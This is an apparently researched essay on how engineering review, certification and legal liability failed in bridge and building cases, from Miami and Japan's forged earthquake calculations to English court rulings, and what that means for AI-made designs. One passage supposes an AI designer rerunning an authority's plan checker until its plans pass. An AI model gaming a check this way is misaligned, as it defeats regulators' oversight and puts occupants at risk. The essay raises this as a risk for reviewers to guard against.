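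ENR's *NTSB Vice Chairman Slams Design-Construction Team for Miami Bridge Collapse* quotes the vice chairman calling that explanation "disingenuous and unconscionable". The reviewer had agreed to the price. But the state's manual also left a gap by not specifically requiring a check of every joint, and a firm looking for work to drop could have read that as permission to skip some.

The bridge fell during one of the omitted construction stages. The plan was to cast a second span later and connect it to the first at the central support, just beyond the joint between members 11 and 12. In March 2018 the main span was still resting alone on its two supports, so nothing was connected to it beyond that joint.

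Leaving out the joints was probably the worse omission. In FIGG's results, the sliding forces at the ends were largest in the finished bridge, so a reviewer who studied only that stage could still have found the problem. A model of the whole truss gives the force in member 11. Multiplying that force by cos θ gives the sliding force, and comparing it with the resistance takes a few more lines of calculation.

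#### A firm that should not have had the job

Florida requires such reviewers to prequalify for the type of work. In July 2016, Louis Berger told FIGG by email that it was prequalified, but it was not. GlobeSt's *NTSB* (2019) reports that a list generated by the transport department's website wrongly included the firm, and that the department later called this a "technical error". The NTSB concluded that the department should have verified the qualification itself, according to Informed Infrastructure's *Load, Capacity Calculation Errors, Inadequate Peer Review Led to Pedestrian Bridge Collapse*.

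It is hard to say how much the missing qualification mattered. The reviewer knew the joints needed checking, so the omission was not due to ignorance. A qualified firm that accepted the same fee might have skipped the same check, although it might have been more likely to refuse.

#### The certificate

The university's contract terms required the reviewer to seal a letter certifying the final design and stating that all comments had been resolved. Louis Berger supplied certification letters. Anyone who relied on them would have believed that an independent firm had examined the bridge, but Louis Berger had not examined the joints.

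The partial review may have been worse than none, because the certificate gave the university and the state a reason to stop asking whether anyone outside FIGG had checked the joints. Without it, they would have known that nobody had.

### How the engineers judged the cracks

The bridge began to crack weeks before it collapsed. On 24 February, as workers removed the temporary supports and the span began to carry its own weight, they heard a loud crack. They found cracking at the joint between members 11 and 12 and at the matching joint at the other end.

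On 10 March, a contractor moved the 950-ton span into place over the road. Workers then released the steel rods that had been squeezing member 11 for the move, and the cracks grew. Engineers often tolerate cracks of up to about 0.4 mm in reinforced concrete. Some of these grew to over 16 mm, more than 40 times that width.

MCM sent photographs on 12 March and wrote that some cracks were rather large and of concern. FIGG replied the next morning, and again that afternoon, that it did not see a safety issue. Because the cracks had grown after workers released the rods, FIGG recommended tightening the rods again.

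The concrete's condition was no longer the same as before the step that was now being reversed. Tightening the two rods would add about 2,500 kN of compression to member 11, and part of that force would act along the joint. The engineer of record regarded the work as restoring an earlier condition, not as changing the design, so nobody outside FIGG reviewed it.

The firm that had to tighten the rods asked whether the engineer of record should analyse the bridge first. MCM answered that FIGG had already evaluated the cracks and found no safety concern, but did not say whether anyone had done the analysis.

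On the morning of 15 March, the engineer of record looked at the cracks in person. At a meeting an hour later, he said they looked more significant than in the photographs, according to minutes by Bolton, Perez, which supervised construction for the university. He still concluded in his presentation that there was no safety concern. Bolton, Perez asked for a peer review of the repairs before anyone carried them out, but preparations for tightening the rods were already under way. The bridge collapsed at about 1:46 pm, immediately after workers finished tightening the rods.

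The two sets of minutes show how unclear responsibility had become. FIGG's minutes record that nobody at the meeting expressed concern about safety, while those by Bolton, Perez record that FIGG assured everyone there was no safety concern. FIGG could take the others' silence as agreement, and they could assume that FIGG's confidence was based on analysis.

The road under the bridge stayed open. WLRN's *Street Should Have Closed before FIU Bridge Collapse, Feds Say* (2019) reports that federal work-safety investigators thought the engineers should have closed it because of the growing cracks. The NTSB blamed five organisations, including the university and the state's transport department, for not stopping the work and closing the road.

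### What carries over to AI-made designs

These two collapses can help show where to look for failures in review, but not how often review fails. Investigators wrote hundreds of pages about these structures because they fell down, and nobody writes such reports about bridges where a reviewer caught the error in time.

#### Connections

Both structures failed at a connection, as did many of those in the American survey of 604 failures. An AI system that sizes beams and struts can easily produce a design without connection calculations. The Fuzhou researchers do not describe any connection checks in their verifier, so every member could pass without anyone having calculated the joints.

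One safeguard that takes little effort is a list of every connection and the page that contains its calculation. In Kansas City, the page number for the hanger rods would have been blank. FIGG did calculate the joint in Miami, so the list would only have shown the reviewer what he had skipped.

AI may also be part of the solution, which is where the comparison with the two collapses is weakest. Louis Berger's reviewer cited a lack of money and time, but a software verifier with the right rule could check the calculations for every joint at every construction stage at little cost. Someone would still have to think of the rule, which is harder for a new type of bridge.

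#### Changes after sign-off

The hanger rods show how a small change can invalidate a check. Suppose the designer of the English footbridge discovers that the deck is loose and specifies bolts to hold the beams' top flanges. Later, the fabricator's AI tool replaces the bolts with clips that are quicker to fit but let the deck slide. The beam, span and loads are unchanged, and the sheet still shows a utilisation of 0.73, but the real figure is 1.62 again.

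In 1979 a change like this took weeks of letters and phone calls, which gave people a chance to notice it. An AI tool could make fifty such changes in an afternoon. It would be reasonable to suspend the sign-off for any part whose supports, restraints or load path change until an engineer has recalculated it. A digital fingerprint can show that a drawing has changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change affects the forces.

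#### The price of the review

AI could reduce review fees even if nobody bargains as hard as FIGG did. Suppose a client normally budgets 10% of the design fee for an independent check. On a $200,000 design, that is $20,000. If AI cuts the design fee to $50,000, the same percentage gives $5,000, although the bridge has just as many joints to check.

Before discussing the price, the client should therefore agree on what the reviewer will examine, and should ask for a new written scope if the fee falls. Hiring the reviewer directly would also help. In Miami, the firm whose work was under review chose the reviewer and negotiated the fee, so no one had to tell the university or the state what was cut from the review when the fee was lowered.

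#### What the certificate leaves out

The reviewer in Miami knew exactly what he had not checked, so better detection would not have helped. The certificate had no place to report the gap, and he had no obligation to report it. One sentence, such as "This review did not cover the joints or the construction stages", would probably have stopped the approval.

IStructE's certificate has a similar weakness, since it uses the same statements for a spot check as for a full check. For AI-made designs, the checker could attach two lists, one of the analyses they ran and one of the parts they did not examine. Software can produce most of the first list, but an engineer has to write the second, because a program's log does not include the checks that nobody thought of.

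#### Who interprets a warning

FIGG judged the cracks with the same understanding of the joint that it had used in the design. An engineer who has calculated that a joint is strong enough will tend to look for a harmless explanation when it cracks. The Australian surveys, in which engineers did not find their own misconceptions, suggest that this is normal.

An AI system that designed a structure could make the same mistake. If an engineer asks it about a crack and it checks its own model, it will again find enough strength at the joint. The Miami collapse is not direct evidence of this, because people there deferred to an experienced engineer, not to software, and they might have doubted a program sooner. In either case, it is safer to have someone else calculate whether the joint is strong enough, using the drawings and the measured cracks, and to close the road until they finish.

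## Japan's falsified calculations of 2005 and the law on official approval

The reviewer in Miami worked for the firm whose bridge it reviewed. A public authority does not depend on the designer for its next job, and in most countries nobody may put up a large building without its approval. In Japan, owners had to get either a local government's building official or a government-authorised private body to confirm that their plans complied with the law before work could start. In November 2005 the construction ministry announced that such offices had confirmed buildings on the basis of forged earthquake calculations.

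### How Aneha altered the calculations

Hidetsugu Aneha held a first-class architect's licence, which in Japan also covers structural design. He did structural calculations as a subcontractor to the architects' offices that clients had hired. Japan's Panel on Infrastructure Development (2006), in *建築物の安全性確保のための建築行政のあり方について*, counted 205 buildings he had been involved in. Of these, 99 had falsified calculations and 90 did not. One contained an honest error, and the other 15 were mostly abandoned or untraceable projects.

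Sometimes he falsified the program's inputs, by reducing the earthquake and floor loads or overstating the strength of the concrete. At other times he changed the results or replaced pages of the printout.

An invented example shows why replacing pages works. The Japanese check divides the horizontal force a building can withstand by the force the code requires, and this ratio, the inverse of a utilisation ratio, must be at least 1. In the example, an apartment block must withstand 10,000 kN but can withstand only 6,000 kN, a ratio of 0.6. If the designer enters half the earthquake load, the required force falls to 5,000 kN and the ratio rises to 1.2. The designer then puts the input pages from the run with the correct load in front of the result pages from the run with the halved load. Every page is genuine output from the program, and the package shows the correct loads and a pass.

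The true ratio was below 0.5 in 33 of the 99 buildings. According to the ministry's emergency investigation committee (*構造計算書偽装問題に関する緊急調査委員会報告書*, 2006), the authorities used 0.5 as the threshold for closing a building, because one below it might collapse in a strong earthquake. They closed 11 blocks of owner-occupied flats. The seller was bankrupt, so the owners had to keep paying mortgages on homes that were now worthless.

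Aneha told officials that three construction companies had threatened to take their business elsewhere unless he used less steel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Architect Jolts Trust in Japan Quake Safety*. Investigators later concluded that he had acted alone from the start (Makino, 2007). Developers had liked his designs because they were cheap and had few columns and walls in the way. He was sentenced to five years in prison for falsifying data for six buildings and giving parliament false testimony about how he began doing so, according to The Japan Times Weekly's *Aneha's five-year sentence confirmed* (2008).

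The forged documents made the panel doubt that he could have done the calculations properly. The software had let him produce a package that looked complete. An AI system that also writes the explanations would make this even easier.

### Why the inspectors passed them

Six private bodies had passed 57 of the buildings, and 29 local authorities had passed the other 42. Private bodies competed on price and speed, and the committee thought this had led some of them to review carelessly. But competition cannot explain why local authorities passed 42 of the buildings.

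Those officials had too much to read. The calculations for a ten-storey building could fill 200 to 300 pages, and an official at one inspection body said that checking everything was impossible, according to The Japan Times Weekly's *Data scam on quake resistance shakes the nation* (2005). When the system began in 1950, building officials had often designed public buildings themselves and knew more than the applicants. They lost that advantage as authorities gave the design work to outside firms and structural engineering became more specialised. The number of new homes also rose from about 270,000 a year to 1.23 million.

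The committee was most critical of how reviewers treated software. The construction minister certified programs for structural calculations, and reviewers came to assume that any output from a certified program complied with the law. They rarely examined the model behind the numbers. In an interim summary, the committee complained that even reviewers had treated a mere tool as absolute. After the affair, the ministry sent about 100 staff to inspect 50 private bodies in under two weeks. The inspections, together with a check of local authorities, found that some reviewers had not looked for abnormal values, or had not compared the member sizes in the calculations with those on the drawings.

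Everyone else relied on the same approval. Some of the architects who had hired Aneha told investigators that they had counted on the authority's confirmation. Some builders doubted the drawings but followed them anyway. As in Kansas City, each party took another's acceptance as evidence that somebody had done the calculation.

### What a software certificate covers

A certificate for a program is evidence that it applies the building code's rules correctly to the data it receives, but not that the data describe the building or that a particular printout came from one run of that program. Developers in Japan also told the committee that they fixed bugs and made updates after certification, so engineers were using versions that differed from the certified ones. An AI company that updates its model every few months would create the same problem on a larger scale.

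After the affair, some authorities refused any calculation that did not come from a certified program. The committee objected that certification does not guarantee a sound calculation, and that this policy would discourage inventive design. The policy would not have stopped Aneha, who submitted the output of certified software.

An approving authority can add to the designer's own checks because it can demand the data files and stop the work without fear of losing a client. It also sees designs from many firms, so it can notice patterns that would not be visible in a single project. But it does not take over the designer's responsibility, and in Japan a design that breaks the law is still illegal after it has been confirmed.

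Even a small number of random checks would probably have exposed Aneha. Suppose the ministry had rerun one application in 20 from the original data, and that a rerun always revealed a forgery. The chance of catching at least one of the 99 would have been

1 − 0.95⁹⁹ = 0.994.

On average, the first forged building to be caught would have been about the twentieth. A single local authority had a much smaller chance of catching one, because the 29 authorities had passed fewer than two of his forged buildings each. The ministry and the prefectures supervised the private bodies, but they mostly checked their staffing and neutrality and hardly ever re-examined an approved design.

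However, rerunning the calculations would not have caught every kind of error. Japan's building research institute helped recheck 103 buildings taken from the private bodies' files and 389 apartment blocks and other buildings from across the country. According to NILIM's *Outline of Research and Activities*, only about 1% were not earthquake-resistant, but 24% of the first group and 13% of the second had errors in their calculations. Most of these errors came from models that did not match the real building. An authority that reruns such a model from the same data will get the same wrong answer, as it would with the footbridge's loose deck.

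### The second review

The revised Building Standards Act took effect in June 2007. *Revised Building Standard Law and the Present Conditions of the Correspondence* (Sumi, 2007) divides it into four parts: more detailed technical rules, a new review of structural calculations, recertification of the programs and stricter examination of applications. A related reform created a specialist licence for structural design.

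The new review is in addition to the ordinary confirmation. The table is based on GFDRR's *Quality Assurance Mechanism for Building Safety*, a World Bank report, and on a flow chart from Oita Prefecture.

| Building | When it needed the second review |
|---|---|
| Timber | Over 13 m tall, or eaves above 9 m |
| Steel | The same heights, or four or more storeys; also some smaller buildings, for example with widely spaced columns |
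| Reinforced concrete | Over 20 m tall; also some smaller buildings with few load-bearing walls |
| Smaller buildings that need a structural calculation | If the designer used a certified program or one of the more advanced methods |

Buildings over 60 m needed the minister's own approval. Reviewers had looked less closely at calculations from certified software, but under the rule in the last row, using that software brought a small building into the second review.

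The building official or private body examined the application, then sent the calculations to a separate organisation that the prefecture's governor had designated. In some prefectures the governor's own staff reviewed them instead. The reviewers were professors of structural engineering and others with comparable knowledge and experience. They looked at how the designer had modelled the building and went through the steps of the calculation. If the designer had used a certified program, the reviewers also received the input data and reran the program with it. The official or private body could not confirm the building until the calculations had passed this review.

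The rerun protects well against replaced pages, because a forged result no longer follows from the data. But only a person who questions the model can find the more common type of error in the institute's sample. The Japan Structural Consultants Association (2008) similarly described the review's original purpose as having someone of equal ability judge the designer's decisions. A year after the change, the association complained that some reviewers misunderstood the law and demanded unnecessary calculations.

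### What the reform cost

Housing starts fell by 43% in August 2007 and 44% in September, Property Week reported. In December the government cut its growth forecast for the year to March 2008 from 2.1% to 1.3% and blamed the stricter permits, according to The Japan Times' *Growth in '07 not going to top 1.3%* (2007).

The forecast was too pessimistic. ESRI, Cabinet Office's *Annual revision of GDP for 2007FY* (2008) shows that the economy grew by 1.9%. But private housing investment fell by 13.0%, which reduced growth by half a percentage point, or about ¥2.5 trillion in an economy of roughly ¥500 trillion. The cost of the second review was only part of this, because owners postponed some projects rather than abandoning them, and other parts of the law and the wider economy also contributed to the fall.

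*Incidence of Strict Quality Standards* (Kawaguchi, Murao and Kambayashi, 2013) examines who bore the cost of the new procedures. These required more hours from first-class architects, and Japan could not train more of them quickly. To separate the law's effect from national trends, the economists used the fact that large apartment blocks are much more common in cities than in the countryside. They estimate that architects in Tokyo earned 30% more after the change without working longer hours. Used flats in the Tokyo area became 15% more expensive relative to detached houses. The price figure is weaker evidence, because other things could have changed the relative price of flats between 2005 and 2010. But it seems right that, in general, if a law suddenly requires more checking and the number of checkers is fixed, much of the money goes into higher pay instead of more checking.

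In January 2008 it took about 100 days on average to approve a building that needed the second review, including preliminary consultations. By late 2010 the average had fallen to about 50 days, according to a later draft report by the ministry's panel, *今後の建築基準制度のあり方について*. The review was still required, so at least half of the initial delay came from how Japan introduced it. Buildings with the simplest calculations, which needed no second review, took about 20 days. The review may therefore have added about a month in the long run, or less, because the buildings that needed it were also more complicated.

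### What Japan later relaxed

In 2010 the ministry let the two reviews run in parallel and allowed applicants to correct more kinds of mistakes without starting again. It also shortened the checklist that private bodies had to file by about 90%, according to a summary from Shimane Prefecture. It exempted more design changes from needing a new confirmation, as long as the changed building clearly still complied. That is sensible for a moved partition, but engineers can mistake a dangerous change for a minor one, as those in Kansas City probably would have with the second hanger rod.

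A 2014 amendment, in force since June 2015, lets owners choose the reviewing organisation and apply to it directly. They can therefore have the structure reviewed early, before a failed calculation forces them to redesign everything else. But a reviewer who depends on being chosen has a reason to be lenient, and critics made the same point about the private bodies in 2005.

The same amendment exempts simpler calculations if an official with advanced structural knowledge examines them. A cabinet order of January 2015 defines these as "Route 2" calculations, which the law allows for buildings up to 31 m tall with fairly evenly arranged columns and walls. In a 2012 survey, about 80% of authorities and private bodies said they could review such calculations alone. These were self-assessments, but the exemption does at least depend on the reviewer rather than on the program that produced the design.

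The ministry also had a practical reason to save reviewers' time. In 2012 Japan had only 124 full-time and 609 part-time reviewers, and about 40% of them were 60 or older.

### England's gateways

Japanese law made approval depend on licensed people, assisted by software. England's current rules for tall residential buildings, introduced after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, also depend on competent people and leave designers free to use AI.

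The Building Safety Act 2022 applies its strictest regime to buildings that contain at least two homes and are at least 18 m tall or have at least seven storeys. It also covers hospitals and care homes of that size during design and construction. The developer must pass three "gateways": at planning permission, before construction and before anyone moves in. The Building Safety Regulator decides the last two. For the second gateway, the Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023 require plans, an explanation of how the building will comply, and a declaration that the client is satisfied with the competence of the main designer and contractor. The regulator has 12 weeks to decide on a new building, but in 2025 many applications took far longer.

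The competence duties are in Part 2A of the Building Regulations 2010 and apply to ordinary buildings as well. Under regulation 11F, an individual designer needs the right "skills, knowledge, experience and behaviours", and a company needs the organisational capability. Under regulation 11G, a company that acts as principal designer, the firm in charge of the design work, must name a human individual to manage that role.

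These regulations do not mention AI. Software is not a person in law, so a firm that has an agent design a block of flats is itself the designer. Using the agent does not break the rules, but the firm needs people who can make sure the design complies. The client must take reasonable steps to check this before appointing the firm, and could ask who in the firm can do the calculation without the agent.

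Section 46A of the Building Act 1984 reserves some of an authority's work for registered building inspectors, who are individuals. Regulations made in 2023 include the assessment of plans in that work. An authority's inspectors can therefore use an AI tool to help assess plans, but the tool cannot replace them.

In England, the developer also has to get the regulator's consent before making a major change after approval, and has to notify the regulator of certain lesser changes.

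### New York: a professional's certificate in place of public review

Under section 28-104.2.1 of New York City's Administrative Code, the buildings department may accept plans with "less than full examination" if a registered architect or licensed engineer certifies that they comply. The department audits some of these projects afterwards and can exclude professionals who abuse the programme. The building code separately requires a structural peer review for certain buildings, including those over 600 feet tall.

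The certifying professional must be human. New York's Education Law requires licensed engineers to be at least 21 years old, have the necessary education and experience, and be of good moral character.

The state's rules on professional conduct also cover work that the signer did not prepare. Section 29.3 of the Rules of the Board of Regents requires engineers who seal such documents to review them thoroughly, write an evaluation that covers the calculations, and keep it for at least six years. The rule is older than language models, but it suits an AI-made design better than Utah's statute does, because an engineer who reviews an agent's finished design must at least leave a record of what they examined.

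For a smaller building, an AI agent may design the structure and one engineer certify it, with no one else checking the calculations before construction. Catching an error then depends on the engineer's review and the chance of an audit. Suppose the department audits 20% of projects, and an audit always finds the error. If a firm's AI system makes the same error in ten buildings, the chance that none of them is audited is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the error occurs in only one building, that chance is 80%. Audits are therefore much better at stopping a repeat offender like Aneha, or a faulty program, than at protecting the residents of any one building.

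### Authorities that check plans with AI

Some authorities have begun to use AI for their own checks. In April 2025 the California governor's office announced that Los Angeles city and county would get eCheck, a program from the Australian company Archistar, to speed up rebuilding after the January fires. It checks drawings against building and zoning rules, and applicants can use it to correct mistakes before they apply.

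The International Building Code, the model for most American building codes, makes a building official responsible for deciding whether plans comply. The official must "examine or cause to be examined" the documents. This wording could allow software to examine them, since it does not require a human examiner, but the decision belongs to the official. Section 18949.28 of California's Health and Safety Code goes further by requiring local plans examiners to have a year's experience and then obtain a professional certificate, which only a person can do.

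A formal human decision did not help in Japan, where officials signed what the certified software had printed. An official with 300 applications that an AI has already marked as passing is in a similar position. The authority could send a random sample of applications to an examiner who does not see the AI's results, then compare the examiner's findings with the AI's. The authority would then know how often the AI misses something, and the examiners would stay in practice.

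Letting applicants run the authority's checker in advance saves everyone time when the errors are honest mistakes. But an AI designer can run it hundreds of times and adjust the plans until they pass. The authority's later run of the same program would then add almost no assurance. IStructE's rule that a checker should not use the designer's language model would also be a good rule for authorities. They could keep a second set of tests that applicants cannot run.

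### Does the EU AI Act apply to design software?

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, such as recruitment, policing and the operation of critical infrastructure. Structural design is not on the list. A program that calculates the walls of a reservoir does not help to operate the city's water supply, unlike one that controls the water pressure, which may qualify as a safety component of critical infrastructure.

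An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by certain EU safety laws, such as the one on lifts, and that needs an outside assessment. An AI controller that stops a lift from overspeeding could qualify. A program used to size the lift shaft does not, because it is not a component of the lift. Using AI software to design a steel beam does not make the software high-risk either, because the EU's regulation on construction products is not one of those laws.

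Even the systems on the list have more time, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed the high-risk duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

An authority's AI plan checker does not seem to be high-risk either. Annex III covers systems that decide whether people can get essential public benefits and services, but a building permit is hard to fit into that category. If a European city wants a human to examine every set of plans, it will have to rely on its national building law.

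## Two English judgments on who pays when a checked design fails

An official approval lets the owner build, but if the structure later fails, anyone who lost money or was hurt has to rely on contracts and the law of negligence. As of December 2026, no English court seems to have decided such a claim about an AI-made design. Two earlier cases are similar, because in both an outside body had issued a certificate before the defects were found. At the Robin Rigg offshore wind farm, the designer and the certifier relied on the same wrong number. In the City of London, a main contractor tried to recover millions from the insurer of a checker whose fee had been £3,978.

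### The foundations at Robin Rigg

The energy company E.ON planned 60 turbines in the Solway Firth and hired the contractor MT Højgaard (MTH) to design and install the foundations. MTH gave the design work to the engineering firm Rambøll. In the Court of Appeal's judgment in *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate and Renewables* (2015), Lord Justice Jackson describes how the foundations worked.

Each turbine stood on a monopile, a single steel tube just over 4 m across, driven into the seabed. A wider tube about 8 m long, called the transition piece, fitted over the top of the pile and carried the tower. Grout filled the 75 mm gap between the two tubes. The weight of the turbine and the transition piece had to pass into the pile through friction between the grout and the steel.

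Designers can strengthen such a connection with shear keys, small beads of weld on the steel that project into the grout. The keys also concentrate stress, which can damage the grout. Around 2000, researchers at the University of Aalborg tested connections against the overturning effect of wind and waves and concluded that the keys were unnecessary. They did not test whether the connection could carry the weight, probably because they assumed it could. When MTH designed Robin Rigg, six of the eight existing offshore wind farms had no shear keys.

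In 2004 the Norwegian society DNV published a design code for offshore turbines, known as J101. Its formula for the friction strength is

strength = (μE / K) × (δ / R),

where μ is the coefficient of friction, E the stiffness of steel, K a factor for the stiffness of the connection, R the radius of the pile and δ the height of the irregularities on the steel surface. A rougher surface grips better. J101 set δ at 0.00037 × R for rolled steel, which for a pile with a radius of 2.15 m gives

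0.00037 × 2,150 mm = 0.8 mm.

The correct value was about a tenth of that. Since the strength is proportional to δ, the calculated strength was about ten times too high, and a connection with an apparent utilisation of 0.3 had an actual utilisation of 3.0. The form of the rule was also wrong, because the roughness of rolled steel does not increase with the size of the pile.

A rough estimate would not have shown a problem. The grout touched about 87 m² of the pile, so the 120-tonne transition piece put a stress of only 0.014 N/mm² on that area. The turbine added to this, but such small stresses look harmless. Rambøll wrote in a memo attached to the tender that the connection "easily can transfer the axial force through friction".

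The contract required MTH to have an independent body evaluate the design. MTH appointed DNV, which had written J101, and DNV approved the foundations. E.ON's own engineer was also satisfied. This was an almost pure common-cause error, because they all relied on one published number. A checker using different software or a different language model would have reached the same result by following the same design code.

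MTH finished the foundations in February 2009. That year, transition pieces began to slip down their piles at another wind farm, Egmond aan Zee. DNV investigated, found the error in J101 and warned the industry in September. The connections at Robin Rigg began to slip in April 2010. Two months later, DNV nevertheless issued a project certificate for the wind farm. E.ON and MTH agreed on a repair cost of €26.25 million and left the courts to decide who should pay.

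One of E.ON's experts argued that the surface roughness in Rambøll's calculation was not credible. A designer who pictured 0.8 mm bumps on rolled steel might have become suspicious. The trial judge was not persuaded, because he thought the expert's evidence relied somewhat on hindsight and treated δ as a measurement, when it was a value chosen to fit test data.

### A careful contractor that still had to pay

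The trial judge found that Rambøll had not been negligent, because using the value in the code was reasonable. If MTH had promised only due care, E.ON would probably have had to pay for the repairs.

But the contract also required the works to be fit for their purpose, and under one sentence of its technical requirements the design "shall ensure a lifetime of 20 years in every aspect without planned replacement". The trial judge held MTH liable for breaking that promise.

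The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2015. Jackson called the sentence "too slender a thread" to support a 20-year guarantee. Most of the contract referred to a *design life* of 20 years, and a structure with such a design life will probably last that long, but not certainly. J101 aims for an annual probability of failure between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. For 60 foundations over 20 years, the less favourable figure gives

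1 − 0.9999^(60 × 20) = 0.11.

Even with a correct formula, there could have been an 11% chance that at least one foundation would fail within 20 years, assuming failures are independent. A contractor that guarantees the life of every foundation takes on that risk as well as the risk of mistakes.

In 2017 the UK Supreme Court unanimously restored MTH's liability. The court's summary of the judgment, *MT Højgaard A/S (Respondent) v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg* (2017), explains that the sentence could mean that the foundations would last 20 years, or only that their design could be expected to last that long. The justices did not have to choose, because MTH had failed on both readings. They also rejected the argument that following J101 was enough, because the technical requirements were only a minimum and MTH was responsible for identifying where the design had to go beyond them.

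A contractor that agrees both to follow a given design and to achieve a given result usually bears the risk that the design cannot achieve it, even if the customer specified or approved the design. But the court accepted, in a passage quoted by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2017), that in some contracts the promised result may cover only the parts of the design that the customer left open.

Chambers, in *Which has priority, design or performance*, takes the ruling to mean that a contractor who bids on a defective specification without checking it "only has himself to blame". That seems harsh on MTH, which had no obvious reason to doubt an international standard. Both sides' experts agreed that shear keys would have prevented the slipping, but MTH needed a reason to choose them. The decision makes more sense as one about risk than about blame, because by promising a result, MTH had agreed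 to pay for mistakes that were nobody's fault.

DNV's approval did not help MTH either. The contract required a contractor that left out shear keys to provide test data, and MTH had provided none. MTH pointed out that DNV and E.ON's engineer had both been satisfied with the design, but the Court of Appeal answered that neither had authority to release MTH from its obligations. The later appeal did not concern this point.

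The Court of Appeal assessed E.ON's damages for the missing tests at only £10, though. The trial judge had found that the tests would probably not have revealed the weakness, so their absence had caused no loss.

### What the checker's certificate was worth at 100 Bishopsgate

The Technology and Construction Court's *Multiplex Construction Europe Ltd v Bathgate Realisations Civil Engineering Ltd* (2021) concerns a 40-storey office tower in London. Multiplex, the main contractor, hired a firm called Dunne, later renamed Bathgate, to build the concrete core. Dunne used a slipform rig, which is temporary equipment that moves up as the core rises. It hired BRM, a consultancy in Dubai, to design the rig and RNP, a London firm, to check the design.

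The British Standard for temporary works and Dunne's contract with Multiplex both required this independent check. It was a category 3 check, so a separate company did it, as on English trunk roads. Burness Paull's *Last “man” standing* adds that the checker should work from the brief, drawings and specification without looking at the designer's calculations.

Dunne went into administration in July 2016, after building 7 of the core's 37 levels. Its replacement found defects in both the core and the rig and considered the rig partly unsafe. Multiplex replaced the rig and claimed more than £12 million in total. It won default judgments against Dunne and BRM, but Dunne was insolvent and BRM apparently had no insurance.

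RNP was in liquidation too, but it had a £5 million insurance policy. A 2010 Act lets people with a claim against an insolvent company pursue its insurer directly. Multiplex therefore had to show that RNP owed it a legal duty. Mr Justice Fraser decided only that question, not whether RNP had done the check badly.

#### Why the checker owed no duty

Multiplex had suffered pure economic loss, meaning that it had lost money but was not claiming for an injury or for damage to its other property. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *The TCC considers whether an independent design checker owed a duty* explains that Multiplex relied on a test called assumption of responsibility, which required RNP to have in effect taken on responsibility to Multiplex as well as to Dunne.

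Fraser gave 15 factual reasons why it had not, and *TCC choose contract over tort* (Musa and Goodlad, 2021) summarises several of them. Dunne had full responsibility to Multiplex for the design. Multiplex had not chosen RNP or seen its terms, did not know which documents RNP had received, and had no contact with RNP before the first certificate. RNP did the check so that Dunne could meet its own obligations. If Multiplex could sue RNP directly, it would bypass the chain of contracts the parties had deliberately set up.

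RNP's fee also mattered, because the claim was about 3,000 times as large. RWK Goodman's *Does a Sub-Contractor’s Design Consultant Owe a Duty of Care* (2021) reports that Fraser thought it unlikely that RNP would have worked for so little if it had expected unlimited liability to the main contractor. He also feared that such a duty would raise insurance premiums for small checking firms.

Multiplex argued that it would otherwise be left without a remedy. Fraser replied that Multiplex had a remedy against Dunne, and that a defendant's ability to pay is legally irrelevant. This did little to help Multiplex. But a main contractor can protect itself against a subcontractor's insolvency when it negotiates the contracts, whereas a checker hired for one task cannot know how much everyone else on the project stands to lose.

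#### What the certificate did and did not promise

Multiplex also argued that the statements in RNP's certificates were warranties, meaning contractual promises. Fraser called this argument weak. According to Prettys' *Case analysis*, he defined a warranty as a "statement made with a contractual purpose", and RNP had no contract with Multiplex. Multiplex replied that it had paid for the check through Dunne, but that money was Dunne's payment under the subcontract.

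RNP therefore promised Multiplex nothing in the certificates. They recorded for Dunne that RNP had done the check the British Standard required. Even the firm that hires a checker should read the wording closely. In *Temporary works design and checks certificate*, a template from CITB, the construction industry's training board, the checker certifies that "reasonable professional skill and care has been used in checking", which can be true even when the design is wrong.

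Multiplex may not have received the certificate as RNP wrote it. Duane Morris' *Multiplex v Bathgate* (2021) reports that RNP's comments and caveats were missing from Multiplex's copy, and that Dunne apparently built a different rig from the one RNP had checked. Fraser did not have to rule on this. If this account is right, Multiplex would have struggled to blame RNP for its losses even if RNP had owed it a duty.

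A main contractor can avoid this problem by getting the certificate directly from the checker, together with digital fingerprints of the drawings it covers.

A main contractor or client usually gains a claim against a checker through a collateral warranty, a short separate contract in which the checker promises them that it has taken care. But Taylor Wessing, in *Duty of care in tort not established in favour of main contractor* (2021), doubts that Multiplex would have asked for one from a firm with such a small role, or that RNP would have agreed. Prettys adds that a warranty may limit the checker's liability, so it might not have covered the full loss. A warranty capped at £100,000 would still be worth having for a footbridge, but not for a tower.

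### Who could claim over the footbridge

Suppose a road authority hires a contractor to design and build the footbridge. The contractor hires a design firm and a separate checking firm, although the rules do not require one for such a small bridge. The design firm's AI agent wrongly assumes the deck restrains the beams, and the designer, the checker and the senior engineer who signs all miss the mistake. Either an inspector notices it later and strengthening the bridge costs £200,000, or nobody notices and the bridge collapses under a pedestrian.

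The table shows the likely position in English law if there are no collateral warranties.

| Claimant | Against the design firm | Against the checking firm | Against the engineer who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client, for the repair cost | Difficult, as there is no contract | Difficult, for the same reason | Difficult, as there is no personal contract |
| Contractor, for the repair cost | Possible under the contract, usually with proof of carelessness | Possible under the contract, with proof of a careless check | Unlikely, as the contract is with the firm |
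| Injured pedestrian | Possible in negligence | Possible in negligence, depending on what the checker was hired to do | Possible in negligence, though the employer normally pays |

#### The client

The client's best claim is against the contractor. If the contractor promised that the bridge would carry its load, the client only has to show that it cannot. It does not matter whether an AI system or a person made the mistake, or how carefully anyone checked the design. If the contractor promised only skill and care, the client has to prove that someone was careless.

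A client that hires a design firm directly can sue it under their contract and in negligence. Estates Gazette's *URS Corporation Ltd v BDW Trading Ltd* reports a case in which a developer sued its engineering firm over the design of buildings the developer no longer owned. The High Court held that the developer's losses fell within the firm's duty of care, and that the right to sue arose no later than the completion of each block, although the developer discovered the alleged defects only in 2019. The Supreme Court dismissed the firm's appeal in May 2025.

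Claims like this can arrive many years after the design. By then the AI company may have withdrawn the model that did the calculation, so the design firm could not rerun it to show what it had asked and received. It is therefore in the firm's interest to keep the prompts, outputs and checks.

#### The contractor

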